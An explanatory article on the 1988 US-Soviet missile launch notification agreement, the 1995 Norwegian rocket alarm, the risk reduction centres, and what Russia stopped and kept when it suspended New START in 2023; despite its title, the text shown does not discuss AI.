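# Russia's continued missile launch notifications after suspending New START, and what they suggest for AI notifications

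## Why do nuclear powers warn each other of missile tests?

New START was the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, the long-range weapons with which each could strike the other's territory. It entered into force in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended the treaty three years before it expired and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, stopped exchanging data about its forces. It also stopped letting American inspectors onto its missile bases. But Moscow said it would keep notifying Washington of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notices give the planned date, launch area and impact area before a missile flies.

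### What an early warning system can and cannot detect

The two countries notify each other about launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are fired from silos or mobile launchers on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Both kinds burn their rocket motors only for the first few minutes. The warheads then coast through space and fall towards their targets.

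An early warning system follows this flight in two stages. In the American system, satellites detect the infrared glow of the motors within minutes of liftoff, and then radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track the missile (Cortino and Murphy 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Soviet Union built a similar system but pointed its satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space and sunlit clouds were less likely to fool the sensor (Forden, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*).

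All of this has to happen fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) puts the flight time from Russian territory to the United States at around 30 minutes, and perhaps half that for a missile from a submarine near the American coast. Officers need some of that time to assess the warning and pass on orders. Analysts cited in the Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that a president would have less than 10 minutes to review the information and decide. A Russian president would have about eight minutes, according to a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman that Senator Pat Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998). Leaders face these deadlines because of a policy called launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's warheads land, while there are still missiles and commanders left to do it.

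Because the stakes are so high, the United States assesses a possible attack using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). This practice has caught false alarms. In November 1979 someone loaded a realistic training tape into the live warning computer, and American command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet strike. Forden writes that officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert. The following June a failed computer chip produced random numbers of attacking missiles, and the same check exposed the error.

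A missile test passes this check because the satellites and radars both correctly detect a real rocket. They measure its heat and trajectory, but cannot determine what is in the nose cone or why someone launched it.

Officers can judge a launch partly by the number of missiles and their direction. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when sunlight on clouds made a new satellite system report several American launches, said afterwards that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. But a single test missile, even one heading for an empty stretch of ocean, could still alarm Russian officers, because they feared that one warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could blind their radars just before the main attack. Submarine launches are even harder to judge, since submarines can fire from many places and from close in.

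Before a test over the sea, states publish warnings that tell pilots and ships which area to avoid. But these warnings don't have to disclose that the hazard is a missile, as *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) points out. A launch notice does disclose this, so an officer watching the radar can match a missile's track to a launch the other side has already announced.

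### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The standard example of a launch that went wrong in this way involved a scientific rocket. On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about a research campaign at Andøya, a rocket range in the far north of Norway. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), the website of the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, reproduces the letter. The ministry listed three rockets, the largest a four-stage Black Brant XII, and gave the coordinates of the launcher and a predicted impact area for each stage, the last of them within 500 kilometres of the North Pole. It could say only that the launch might come on any morning between 15 January and 10 February, because the scientists needed the right conditions. The ministry asked the embassies to pass all this to their national authorities and added that no reply was necessary, so the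 exchange itself gave Norway no way to learn whether anyone in Moscow had read the letter.

The Black Brant went up on 25 January to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but this one was much bigger than its predecessors and about the size of the Trident II, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). It climbed to nearly 1,500 kilometres from a region that Cold War planners had regarded as a likely corridor for a missile attack. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said shortly afterwards that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight.

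In Hoffman's account, which Roberts reprinted, the object could have hit the Kola Peninsula, the home of Russia's northern nuclear submarines, in five or six minutes. The radar operators could expect a reprimand for a panicky false alarm. But they also remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square, and they did not want to let the next intruder through. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty weighed the same risks and passed the alert upwards.

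Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alert went. In Hoffman's version, which draws on Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase, the alert set off all three briefcases, and President Boris Yeltsin spoke by telephone with his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff while they followed the rocket on their terminals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Yeltsin announced the day after the alert that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

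Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) puts such accounts next to Russian ones, many of which are much calmer. Podvig thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, though it probably reached the command centre of the early-warning forces. He found it quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10. His main reason is that the system does not launch anything in response to a single missile, and the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, says the alert activated the briefcase, but that the alert level dropped back within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews.

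Some in Russia also had reasons to play the episode up. The war in Chechnya was damaging the country's military reputation, and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to fend off a takeover by another branch of the armed forces. Publicity about a vigilant radar service and a president with his nuclear briefcase helped with both problems.

Forden takes the danger seriously but argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on the way, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields continuously. This is only partly reassuring, because the radar crews feared a missile from a submarine. Those satellites watched missiles on land, and Hoffman reports that Russia's coverage of the oceans was incomplete.

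Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as Podvig noted in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, so outsiders can't settle the matter from documents. The calmer accounts seem more likely to be right. They fit what specialists know of Russian procedure and the testimony of R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who told Congress that Russia had gone on some sort of alert, short of a full strategic one. On those accounts, the alarm at the radar station and in the warning command was real, but there is no good evidence that Russia came close to firing. The alarm is still worrying because it happened in a year when relations were good. There was confusion in Norway too. The Oslo Nuclear Project, which has worked through Norwegian archives, records the shock there when a Russian media report alleged that the Russian military had shot a missile down.

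Roberts told the Senate that the letter "got lost in the mail". Others blame the Russian foreign ministry for not alerting the General Staff, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. Podvig suggests that the Russians may have registered the letter without noticing how big the rocket would be. After 600 uneventful launches from Andøya, the operators may have expected another like them. Either way, they lacked the information that would have explained what they saw on their screens.

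The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch because it applies only to American and Soviet (now Russian) ICBMs and SLBMs. Norway also had no counterpart to the risk reduction centres, the permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange launch notifications. According to Chatham House, Russia and Norway still have no such system. Washington later promoted a joint US-Russian warning centre, which Forden dismisses on the ground that in 1995 it would only have helped to get the launch notice through. Judging by the Andøya letter, that help would have been quite valuable.

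### What New START required

Launch notices are meant to reduce the risk that a country mistakes a single launch for an attack. New START required Russia and the United States to share far more information because it limited the size of their arsenals.

Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It could have no more than 800 launchers, deployed or not and including bombers, so that neither side could keep a large stock of empty launchers and fill them quickly. Satellites can help count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile, which can carry several. The treaty therefore used overlapping checks, according to the U.S. State Department (2010): satellites and other national means of observation, which neither side was to interfere with, as well as data exchanges, notifications, inspections and some sharing of flight-test data.

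The other measures built on the data exchange. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that the two countries compiled a database of their strategic forces and updated it every six months. They also exchanged lists of how many warheads were on individual missiles. Between updates, each side kept the other notified of changes to its weapons and facilities.

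Inspectors then checked the data on the ground. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) gives the annual quota for each side as 18 inspections:

| Inspection | Number a year | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Type One | 10 | Sites with deployed and non-deployed systems |
| Type Two | 8 | Sites with only non-deployed systems |

On a Type One visit to a missile base, inspectors came at short notice, chose one ICBM or SLBM, and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to count them. Although one missile is a tiny sample, the visits deterred cheating because a country that had put extra warheads on some of its missiles could not know which one the inspectors would pick.

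Flight-test data, known as telemetry, are the measurements a missile broadcasts or records as it flies, including its acceleration and how its stages and guidance perform. The 1991 START I treaty gave each side access to these data from the other's test launches, with a few exceptions. New START limited the exchange to an agreed number of launches a year.

### How much each kind of transparency reveals

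People often speak of all these measures together as "transparency", which hides how unequal they are. It is useful to separate three kinds.

A launch notice gives the other side the date, launch area and impact area of a single launch, and it is out of date within days. It does not disclose how many missiles the sender has, how many warheads they carry or how well they work. Satellites and radars would reveal most of the notice's contents anyway once the missile left the ground, so the notice is useful because it arrives earlier.

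A data declaration lists how many missiles, launchers and bombers a state has in its whole force, where they are, and how the warheads are spread among them. It gives observers much more information than they could get from any single launch, including some that satellites can't collect, but all of it is self-reported.

An on-site inspector can check what a state says by choosing, within the rules, what to look at up close. But the host has to let a rival's officials into a working nuclear base, where they may notice things that no treaty requires it to show them, which is why the warheads were covered.

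Sharing telemetry from a missile test is riskier than sharing a launch notice, even though both concern a single flight. The notice contains only the time and place of a flight that satellites would detect within minutes, whereas the telemetry lets the other side's engineers study how the missile performs.

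## What does the 1988 agreement require, and how is a notice sent?

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It took effect the same day and has only six articles. The U.S. Department of State has published the full text with a short history.

### The six articles

The main duty, in Article I, is to notify the other country at least 24 hours before any launch of an ICBM or SLBM. The launching country must send the notice through the risk reduction centres and state the planned date, launch area and impact area. Short flights and flights that stay over the launching country's own territory are not exempt.

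Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned launch date. If the launch slips within those four days or is cancelled, the sender doesn't have to send another notice. This helps test crews, who may have to wait for weather or repairs, but the other side can't tell a delayed test from a cancelled one until the four days are over.

Article III sets out how precisely a notice must identify the launch and impact areas. For a launch from land, the sender names the area the missile will leave from. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name the quadrant of the ocean (a ninety-degree sector covering roughly a quarter of it) or a body of water such as a sea or bay. The drafters presumably wanted to protect the submarines, which depend on staying hidden. For the impact area, the sender must give coordinates, either for the corners of the area or for the centre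 of a circle with a stated radius. It decides how big to make the area, so it can keep the exact aim point to itself.

Under Article IV, the two countries consult, when both agree to, on how the agreement is working and whether to amend it. Article V leaves their duties under other agreements unchanged. Under Article VI, the agreement has no end date, and either country can leave 12 months after giving written notice.

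The 1988 agreement provides for no inspections and sets up no commission to hear complaints. It also has no clause that lets a country suspend it temporarily. Nothing in the text ties it to START or any other arms treaty, so the duty to send launch notices continues even if one of those treaties ends.

### A worked example

Suppose the US Air Force plans to fly an unarmed Minuteman III, its land-based ICBM, on 10 June from Vandenberg, California, to the Kwajalein test range in the Marshall Islands. The fields below follow the New START launch notice form published by the US Department of Defense, but the entries are invented.

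| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned date of launch | 10 June |
| Launch area | Vandenberg |
| Impact area | Circle with a radius of 100 km, centred on 09-00N, 167-30E |
| Single launch or more than one | Single |
| Telemetry frequencies, if applicable | Blank |
| Remarks | None |

The 1988 agreement requires only the date and the two areas.

The U.S. Department of State's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the American procedure. The agency responsible for the test drafts the notice and sends it to the centre in Washington, usually electronically. The watch officers proofread it and check that it uses the right format and complies with the treaty. Other staff review it again, and then the centre transmits it in English, in this example on 8 June, well before the deadline. The Russian centre has to translate the notice and get it to the people who watch the radars.

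On the morning of 10 June the crew finds a fault that will take two days to fix. The United States sends no new notice, because the first is still valid, and the missile flies on 12 June. A Russian officer who sees it can check the notice, which announced a launch from Vandenberg towards the Marshall Islands, and confirm that the date falls within the four days. If the repair had taken a week, the notice would have expired, and the United States would have had to send a new one at least 24 hours before the launch.

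A Russian notice arrives in Washington in Russian. The watch officers translate it and send it to the American agencies that deal with arms control. If a message is urgent, they telephone the military and intelligence agencies, on a secure line where necessary, without waiting for the written version.

The fixed form makes all of this quicker because each piece of information has an agreed place and wording. The sender doesn't have to compose a diplomatic letter, and a computer can sometimes translate the notice. The fixed form also makes a notice politically easier to send. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, point out that such messages are in effect authorised in advance, so no senior official has to decide each time whether to talk to the other side.

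### The risk reduction centres

In the early 1980s, American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted centres in Washington and Moscow that would keep a 24-hour watch for nuclear incidents, help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. The agreement that the two governments signed in September 1987 gave the centres the much smaller job of passing on the notifications that other agreements require.

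According to CIA reports from the talks found by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American delegation had suggested various roles for the centres, but the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear one. These reports count against some American commentators' suspicion that the Reagan administration shrank the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The hotline between the two heads of government remained separate.

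The United States put its centre in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its centre in the Defence Ministry. They opened in the spring of 1988 with identical fax machines, which sent pages over two satellite circuits and encrypted them with random data from floppy disks, as the 1987 agreement specified. When Time visited the American centre in 2023, its lines to Russia ran over both satellites and undersea cables, and it had two backup sites.

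The American centre works in three eight-hour shifts, and an officer qualified in Russian is always on duty. Every two hours the operators test the line by contacting their counterparts in Moscow, so they should discover a fault long before anyone needs to send something urgent.

Launch notices are a tiny part of the messages the two centres exchange. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 messages, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Almost all concerned the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with shorter ranges than ICBMs. In 2022 the American centre received 891 notifications under New START and sent 1,182. It also handles messages about chemical weapons, conventional forces and cyber incidents, and has more than 50 foreign partners.

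It is hard to say how many of these messages are launch notices. The director of the American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov a breakdown of its traffic from 2017 to 2022, but it has no separate line for the 1988 agreement. The centre probably counted launch notices under New START, which had its own form for them.

The notices are secret because the 1987 agreement makes everything that passes between the centres confidential unless both countries agree otherwise. The first START treaty also restricted its own launch notices specifically. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), each side could publish the contents of most of the other's notifications after three months, but not those about missile flight tests.

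### How the centres have done in crises

Either country may also use the line for messages that no treaty requires. The best-known example dates from 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the American military's usual link with Moscow just as US forces were going on alert, and Washington worried about how this would look to Russia. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the centre tell the Russian Defence Ministry that the United States had moved to DEFCON 3 because of the emergency and that the move was not directed at Russia. (The State Department later described this as the highest alert level, but DEFCON 3 is the middle of five.)

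The message got through quickly when another channel had failed, but it may not have prevented anything. Relations were fairly good at the time, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help. Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, strongly supports the centres, but she and Zhukov concede that little public evidence links the centres' work to the absence of an accidental nuclear war.

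Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the letter Norway sent before its 1995 rocket launch, which never reached the radar crews. They argue that the warning would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to write to the Russian centre. It would at least have arrived inside the Defence Ministry, closer to the radar crews, though someone there would still have had to pass it on.

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States evidently thought that even a properly announced missile launch might look like a threat. After Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime", the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, postponed an ICBM test planned for that weekend, as Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. The line to Moscow was working, so the United States could have announced the test as usual. The Pentagon also opened a separate line to the Russian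 Defence Ministry to prevent incidents around Ukraine.

### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement does not cover land-based missiles of intermediate range. It applies only to SLBMs and ICBMs, and US-Soviet arms control defines an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. This gap hardly mattered in May 1988, because the INF Treaty was about to remove the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It has mattered again since that treaty ended in 2019. Russia notified Washington in 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine, though the agreement did not require it to.

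The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles, whatever their range. They fly through the atmosphere under power, more like small aircraft than ballistic missiles.

The 1988 agreement mentions only ICBMs and SLBMs, so most space launches are outside it too. Alberque and colleagues write that the two countries exchange notices of space launches as part of their compliance with the agreement. If they do, they go beyond its text. The American centre also announces space launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 code that includes launch notices. It sent its first notice under the code in May 2010, the day before the space shuttle Atlantis took off.

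The agreement doesn't require the sender to identify the type of missile or what it is carrying, even for the missiles it covers. A notice therefore can't prove that a launch is harmless, because a government planning an attack could announce a test and put a live warhead on the missile.

The flight path offers some protection against this trick. Radar will soon show whether a missile is heading for the announced patch of ocean, where it threatens nobody, or somewhere else. An attacker would also gain little from a single disguised missile, because it could not destroy the other side's nuclear forces. But Russian officers feared that even a lone missile could be used to blind their radars. A notice works best when the officers who receive it already think an attack is unlikely and are looking for an innocent explanation.

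A notice also cannot help with an alarm when no missile has flown, such as the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. It might even make things slightly worse, because once every real test comes with a notice, a launch that appears on the screen without one looks more suspicious.

### From the 1971 agreement to the Moscow summit

The United States and the Soviet Union first promised each other launch notices in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State). The agreement, often called the Accident Measures Agreement, was signed in Washington in September 1971. It came out of the first round of strategic arms talks, where both delegations had worried about a war starting by accident. Each country agreed to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to report unidentified objects on its warning systems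 if they could create a risk of war.

Article 4 covered planned launches only if the missile would fly beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country. This left out a lot of ordinary testing. A Soviet missile flying from Plesetsk, in the north-west, to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula stayed within Soviet territory, and an American missile flying from California to the Marshall Islands wasn't heading for the Soviet Union.

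Later agreements closed only part of the gap. For launches over international waters, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required only the general hazard warnings that states publish for pilots and ships. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979, would have required notice of ICBM launches that left national territory and of all multiple ICBM launches. The State Department's history makes clear that it did not cover SLBMs, although Alberque and colleagues write that it did. The treaty never came into effect, because President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate's consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

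In November 1982 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each announce every test of an ICBM or SLBM, whatever its direction, and every test of an intermediate-range land-based missile. These measures would have required little of either side, but the Soviet Union would not agree to them outside a complete arms treaty. The proposal was delayed further when the dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe halted the strategic arms talks in December 1983.

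The talks resumed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By the spring of 1988 the negotiators had put very similar wording on launch notices into the joint draft of START, the treaty that was to cut the two countries' strategic weapons, but the rest of the treaty was far from ready. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the Americans proposed making the launch notices a separate agreement when the foreign ministers met in Geneva in mid-May, and the Soviet side accepted on Sunday 29 May and handed over a draft much like the American one. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the finished text on Tuesday 31 May, during Reagan's summit with Gorbachev in Moscow.

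Both sides had already settled most of the wording, which helped them reach the 1988 agreement. The summit probably also helped by giving the two governments a reason to want something they could sign. They didn't sign START itself until July 1991.

### What START I and New START added

The 1991 treaty later called START I put launch notices back into an arms treaty and made them more detailed. Notices were required for any flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, explicitly including the use of such a missile to carry something into the upper atmosphere or space. Besides the date and the two areas, the sender had to give the radio frequencies the missile would use to broadcast its telemetry and how the signal would be modulated, so that the other side could tune its receivers and record the data. The sender also had to disclose any plan to encrypt the data or seal it in a capsule instead of broadcasting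 it.

New START kept a smaller version of START I's telemetry provisions, so Alberque and colleagues are only partly right that these lapsed with START I in December 2009. The New START form has a field for frequencies and modulation. Under the telemetry rules published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a country had to fill it in when it was considering sharing the data from a launch. The form also distinguishes a single launch from several, which the 1988 text does not require.

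These extra details depended on New START and lost their legal basis when it expired.

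## What did Russia stop in 2023, and what did it keep?

Inspections had stopped well before Russia suspended New START. The two governments agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a chronology in an American law journal. On 8 August the United States told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and within a day Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection.

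Russia invoked the treaty's clause on temporary exemptions, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States. The State Department answered that the clause applied only to specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had not named any.

The two sides were due to discuss the dispute in Cairo in late November 2022, at a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled problems in carrying out the treaty. Russia called off the session shortly before it began and blamed the state of relations with Washington. The treaty still gave the two sides 45 days to meet, but Russia refused to set a new date. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that in January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach over both the original dispute and the refusal to meet. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the finding on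 8 February, while reaffirming its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty.

### The suspension and its two exceptions

Thirteen days later, on 21 February, Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing from the treaty. The Foreign Ministry said later that day that Russia would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits for as long as the treaty lasted, and would go on exchanging notices of ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told reporters that Moscow considered these two commitments "enough to ensure predictability" for the time being, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

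Both chambers of parliament approved the suspension law on 22 February. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Putin signed it on 28 February and it took effect the same day. The law left the president to decide whether to resume the treaty.

Russian officials seem to have waited for the law before they stopped anything new. On 27 February, six days after the speech, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that New START notifications were still arriving that day (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023)). The notifications ended on 28 February.

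### Two answers in two days

The next exchange of force data was due at the end of March. The United States offered to go ahead with it, but Russia refused, so on 28 March the United States announced that it would withhold its data too.

On 29 March a reporter asked Ryabkov whether the suspension extended to warnings of test launches. Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended* quotes his reply as "There won't be notifications at all." He added that this didn't depend on what the United States did. News agencies reported that Russia would no longer tell the Americans about its missile tests.

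Ryabkov corrected this the following day. He said Russia had suspended every exchange under New START but would still abide by the 1988 agreement, and that it had explained its position to Washington orally and in a written note. "There is no ambiguity here," he told reporters, according to TASS's *Russia to continue voluntary notifications with US for missile launches*.

The most likely explanation is that Ryabkov was thinking only of New START on 29 March. The treaty had its own clause on launch notices, which required each side to send them in accordance with the 1988 agreement, as the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains. One Russian message therefore met two obligations. The suspension removed only the New START obligation, so Ryabkov could truthfully say that notices under that treaty had ended, even though Russia still had to send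 the same information under the 1988 agreement. But the reporter had asked about test warnings in general, and Ryabkov's answer did not suggest any exception.

TASS added to the confusion by calling the remaining notices voluntary in its headline. In the fuller quotation, and in Interfax's *Russian-U.S. Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 still valid*, Ryabkov used "voluntary" to describe the numerical limits. The 1988 agreement is a binding treaty, so Russia cannot stop sending launch notices at will.

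Reporters also asked whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that New START had covered. Ryabkov wouldn't say, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023). The texts of the two agreements suggest that it does, and that it covers slightly more. New START left out some older missiles, such as the American Trident I, but the 1988 agreement still required notice of any launch of one.

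### The American response

For three months the United States kept sending Russia the routine New START notifications about American missiles and launchers, although it was getting none back. The two governments spoke again in late May, but Moscow refused to change course. On 1 June Washington stopped sending those notifications. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearance for their aircraft, and declined to hand over telemetry from American missile tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to abide by.

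In the same announcement, the United States said it was still sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. It also continued sending notices under a related 1989 agreement, under which each country tells the other at least 14 days ahead about one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. That agreement also uses the risk reduction centres, has no end date and allows either side to leave on 12 months' notice (NonproArchive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990)).

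The table shows the status of each obligation after 1 June 2023. It combines the State Department's dates with a list that Bugos compiled that summer for the Arms Control Association.

| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Kept, as a voluntary step | Kept, as a treaty duty |
| On-site inspections | Paused by agreement in March 2020; refused from August 2022 | Paused by agreement in March 2020; ready to host from June 2022; refused from 1 June 2023 |
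| Meetings of the treaty's commission | Refused from November 2022 | Willing to meet |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Stopped; missed the update due in March 2023 | Stopped on 30 March 2023, but published its overall totals |
| Notifications of changes to weapons and facilities | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry from missile tests | Stopped under the suspension | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
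| Launch notices (1988 agreement) | Continued | Continued |
| Notices of major bomber exercises (1989 agreement) | Continued, according to Bugos | Continued |

Russia's entry in the last row is less certain than the one above it, because in its statement of 21 February the Foreign Ministry promised launch notices but did not mention exercises.

The loss from the suspension was still large. By 1 February 2023, Russia and the United States had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START.

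### What the promise to keep the limits was worth

Russia's two exceptions differed in legal force. Russia said the suspension had released it from the treaty's limits and that it was respecting them voluntarily. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, called this "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill", the Arms Control Association reported. In January 2024 Ryabkov said Russia would stay within the limits unless further "destabilizing steps" by Washington made doing so meaningless.

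Russia's promise to stay within the warhead limit was also hard to check. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. It could have broken the limit by putting two more warheads on missiles it already had, and satellites would not have detected them. The United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads for March 2023, 131 below the limit.

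*Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) reports that the State Department judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit in 2023, but could not verify this. Launch notices are easier to check because American satellites will detect a missile launched without one.

### What the United States no longer learned about a test

A notice under the 1988 agreement gives the date, launch area and impact area. Under New START, until Russia suspended it, the United States also learned much more about the missile itself, some of it long before the launch.

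The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes these messages. Russia had to give notice 48 hours before a solid-fuelled ICBM or SLBM left the factory, including its type and its unique identifier, a kind of serial number. American satellites could then watch it leave. Russia also had to report when the first prototype of a new missile arrived at a declared facility, with enough detail to distinguish it from existing types. When Russia moved an ICBM to or from the test range it leases in Kazakhstan, it had to report the move within five days.

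The launch notice could also include telemetry frequencies, and for some launches the launching country later shared the telemetry recordings. Within five days of the flight, the country had to send another message removing the missile from the shared database and giving its type and, if it had one, its unique identifier.

In April 2023, the Russian Defence Ministry said it had fired an "advanced" ICBM from Kapustin Yar, a range in southern Russia, but did not name the missile. New START would have required Russia to tell the Americans the missile's type within the week, but the 1988 agreement did not. American sensors could still follow the flight, but analysts had to work out the type themselves.

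None of this information is needed to tell a test from an attack. For that, the officer watching the radar needs to know when and where a missile will fly, and both governments continued to share those details.

### The reasons each government gave

Russia's oldest complaint was about weapons that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted under the treaty. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) lists 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. Moscow said it couldn't reliably confirm the conversions. The Russian Foreign Ministry said Washington had wrongly removed more than 100 weapons in total from the count by converting or renaming them.

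The United States replied that it had shown Russia the converted items, as the treaty required, and that the two sides had agreed on extra voluntary measures to address Russian concerns. It added that Russia was free to inspect the items (U.S. State Department, *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty*, 2023). It also said that Russian inspectors already had visas and that their aircraft had usable routes.

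Russia's more serious objection to inspections concerned the war. Ukraine had attacked Russian bases that were open to inspection under the treaty, and the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of helping with intelligence and technical support. The ministry called Washington's demand for access to the same bases "utterly cynical". Putin argued that Russia couldn't accept American inspectors while the United States and its NATO allies were openly trying to defeat it in Ukraine. The State Department answered that inspections did not threaten Russian security, because the treaty gave the host country ways to protect its sites.

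The ministry treated the American role in the attacks as obvious and offered no evidence for it. Still, a government at war would understandably not want officials from a country arming its enemy to walk around its bomber bases, whatever the treaty let it cover up. This objection explains fairly well why Russia refused inspections, but much less well why it also stopped the data exchange and would not attend a meeting in Cairo.

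Other grievances had little to do with how the treaty worked. The ministry complained about American missile defences and NATO's nuclear policy. Putin wanted the British and French arsenals taken into account before talks could resume. On 1 March Ryabkov said the suspension would last at least until the United States gave up its "hostile policy", especially on Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

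That condition is the best clue to Russia's motive. If the converted bombers had been the main problem, Moscow could have asked for changes to them. It had also agreed in 2021 to extend New START for five years, despite having made the same complaint for some time. Heather Williams, an arms control analyst whom Bugos quotes, concluded that Russia was probably trying to use the treaty as leverage to reduce American support for Ukraine, and that the attempt had failed. The State Department said the suspension would not change that support.

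### Was the suspension lawful?

New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia's suspension may still have been legal, because a state can also rely on the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Under those rules, a state may suspend a two-party treaty, in whole or in part, if the other party has committed a material breach, either by violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or by repudiating the treaty without legal grounds. A state may also suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but this is much harder to establish. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations. A state can't use this argument if it caused the change by breaking its own obligations to the other party.

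The Russian Foreign Ministry used both grounds. It accused the United States of material breach, chiefly over the conversions. It also cited the mutual trust and cooperation mentioned in the treaty's preamble, and said that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change. Its statement urged Washington to avoid steps that might hinder the treaty's resumption, which is close to what the convention requires of both parties during a suspension.

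The United States declared the suspension "legally invalid" on 15 March 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) gives the clearest account of the American reasoning. Russia had based the suspension on an American breach, but the United States held that there had been no breach, so Russia was still bound by the treaty and violated it every time it failed to meet an obligation. The United States also held that the response to Russia's own invasion could not excuse Russia from its obligations.

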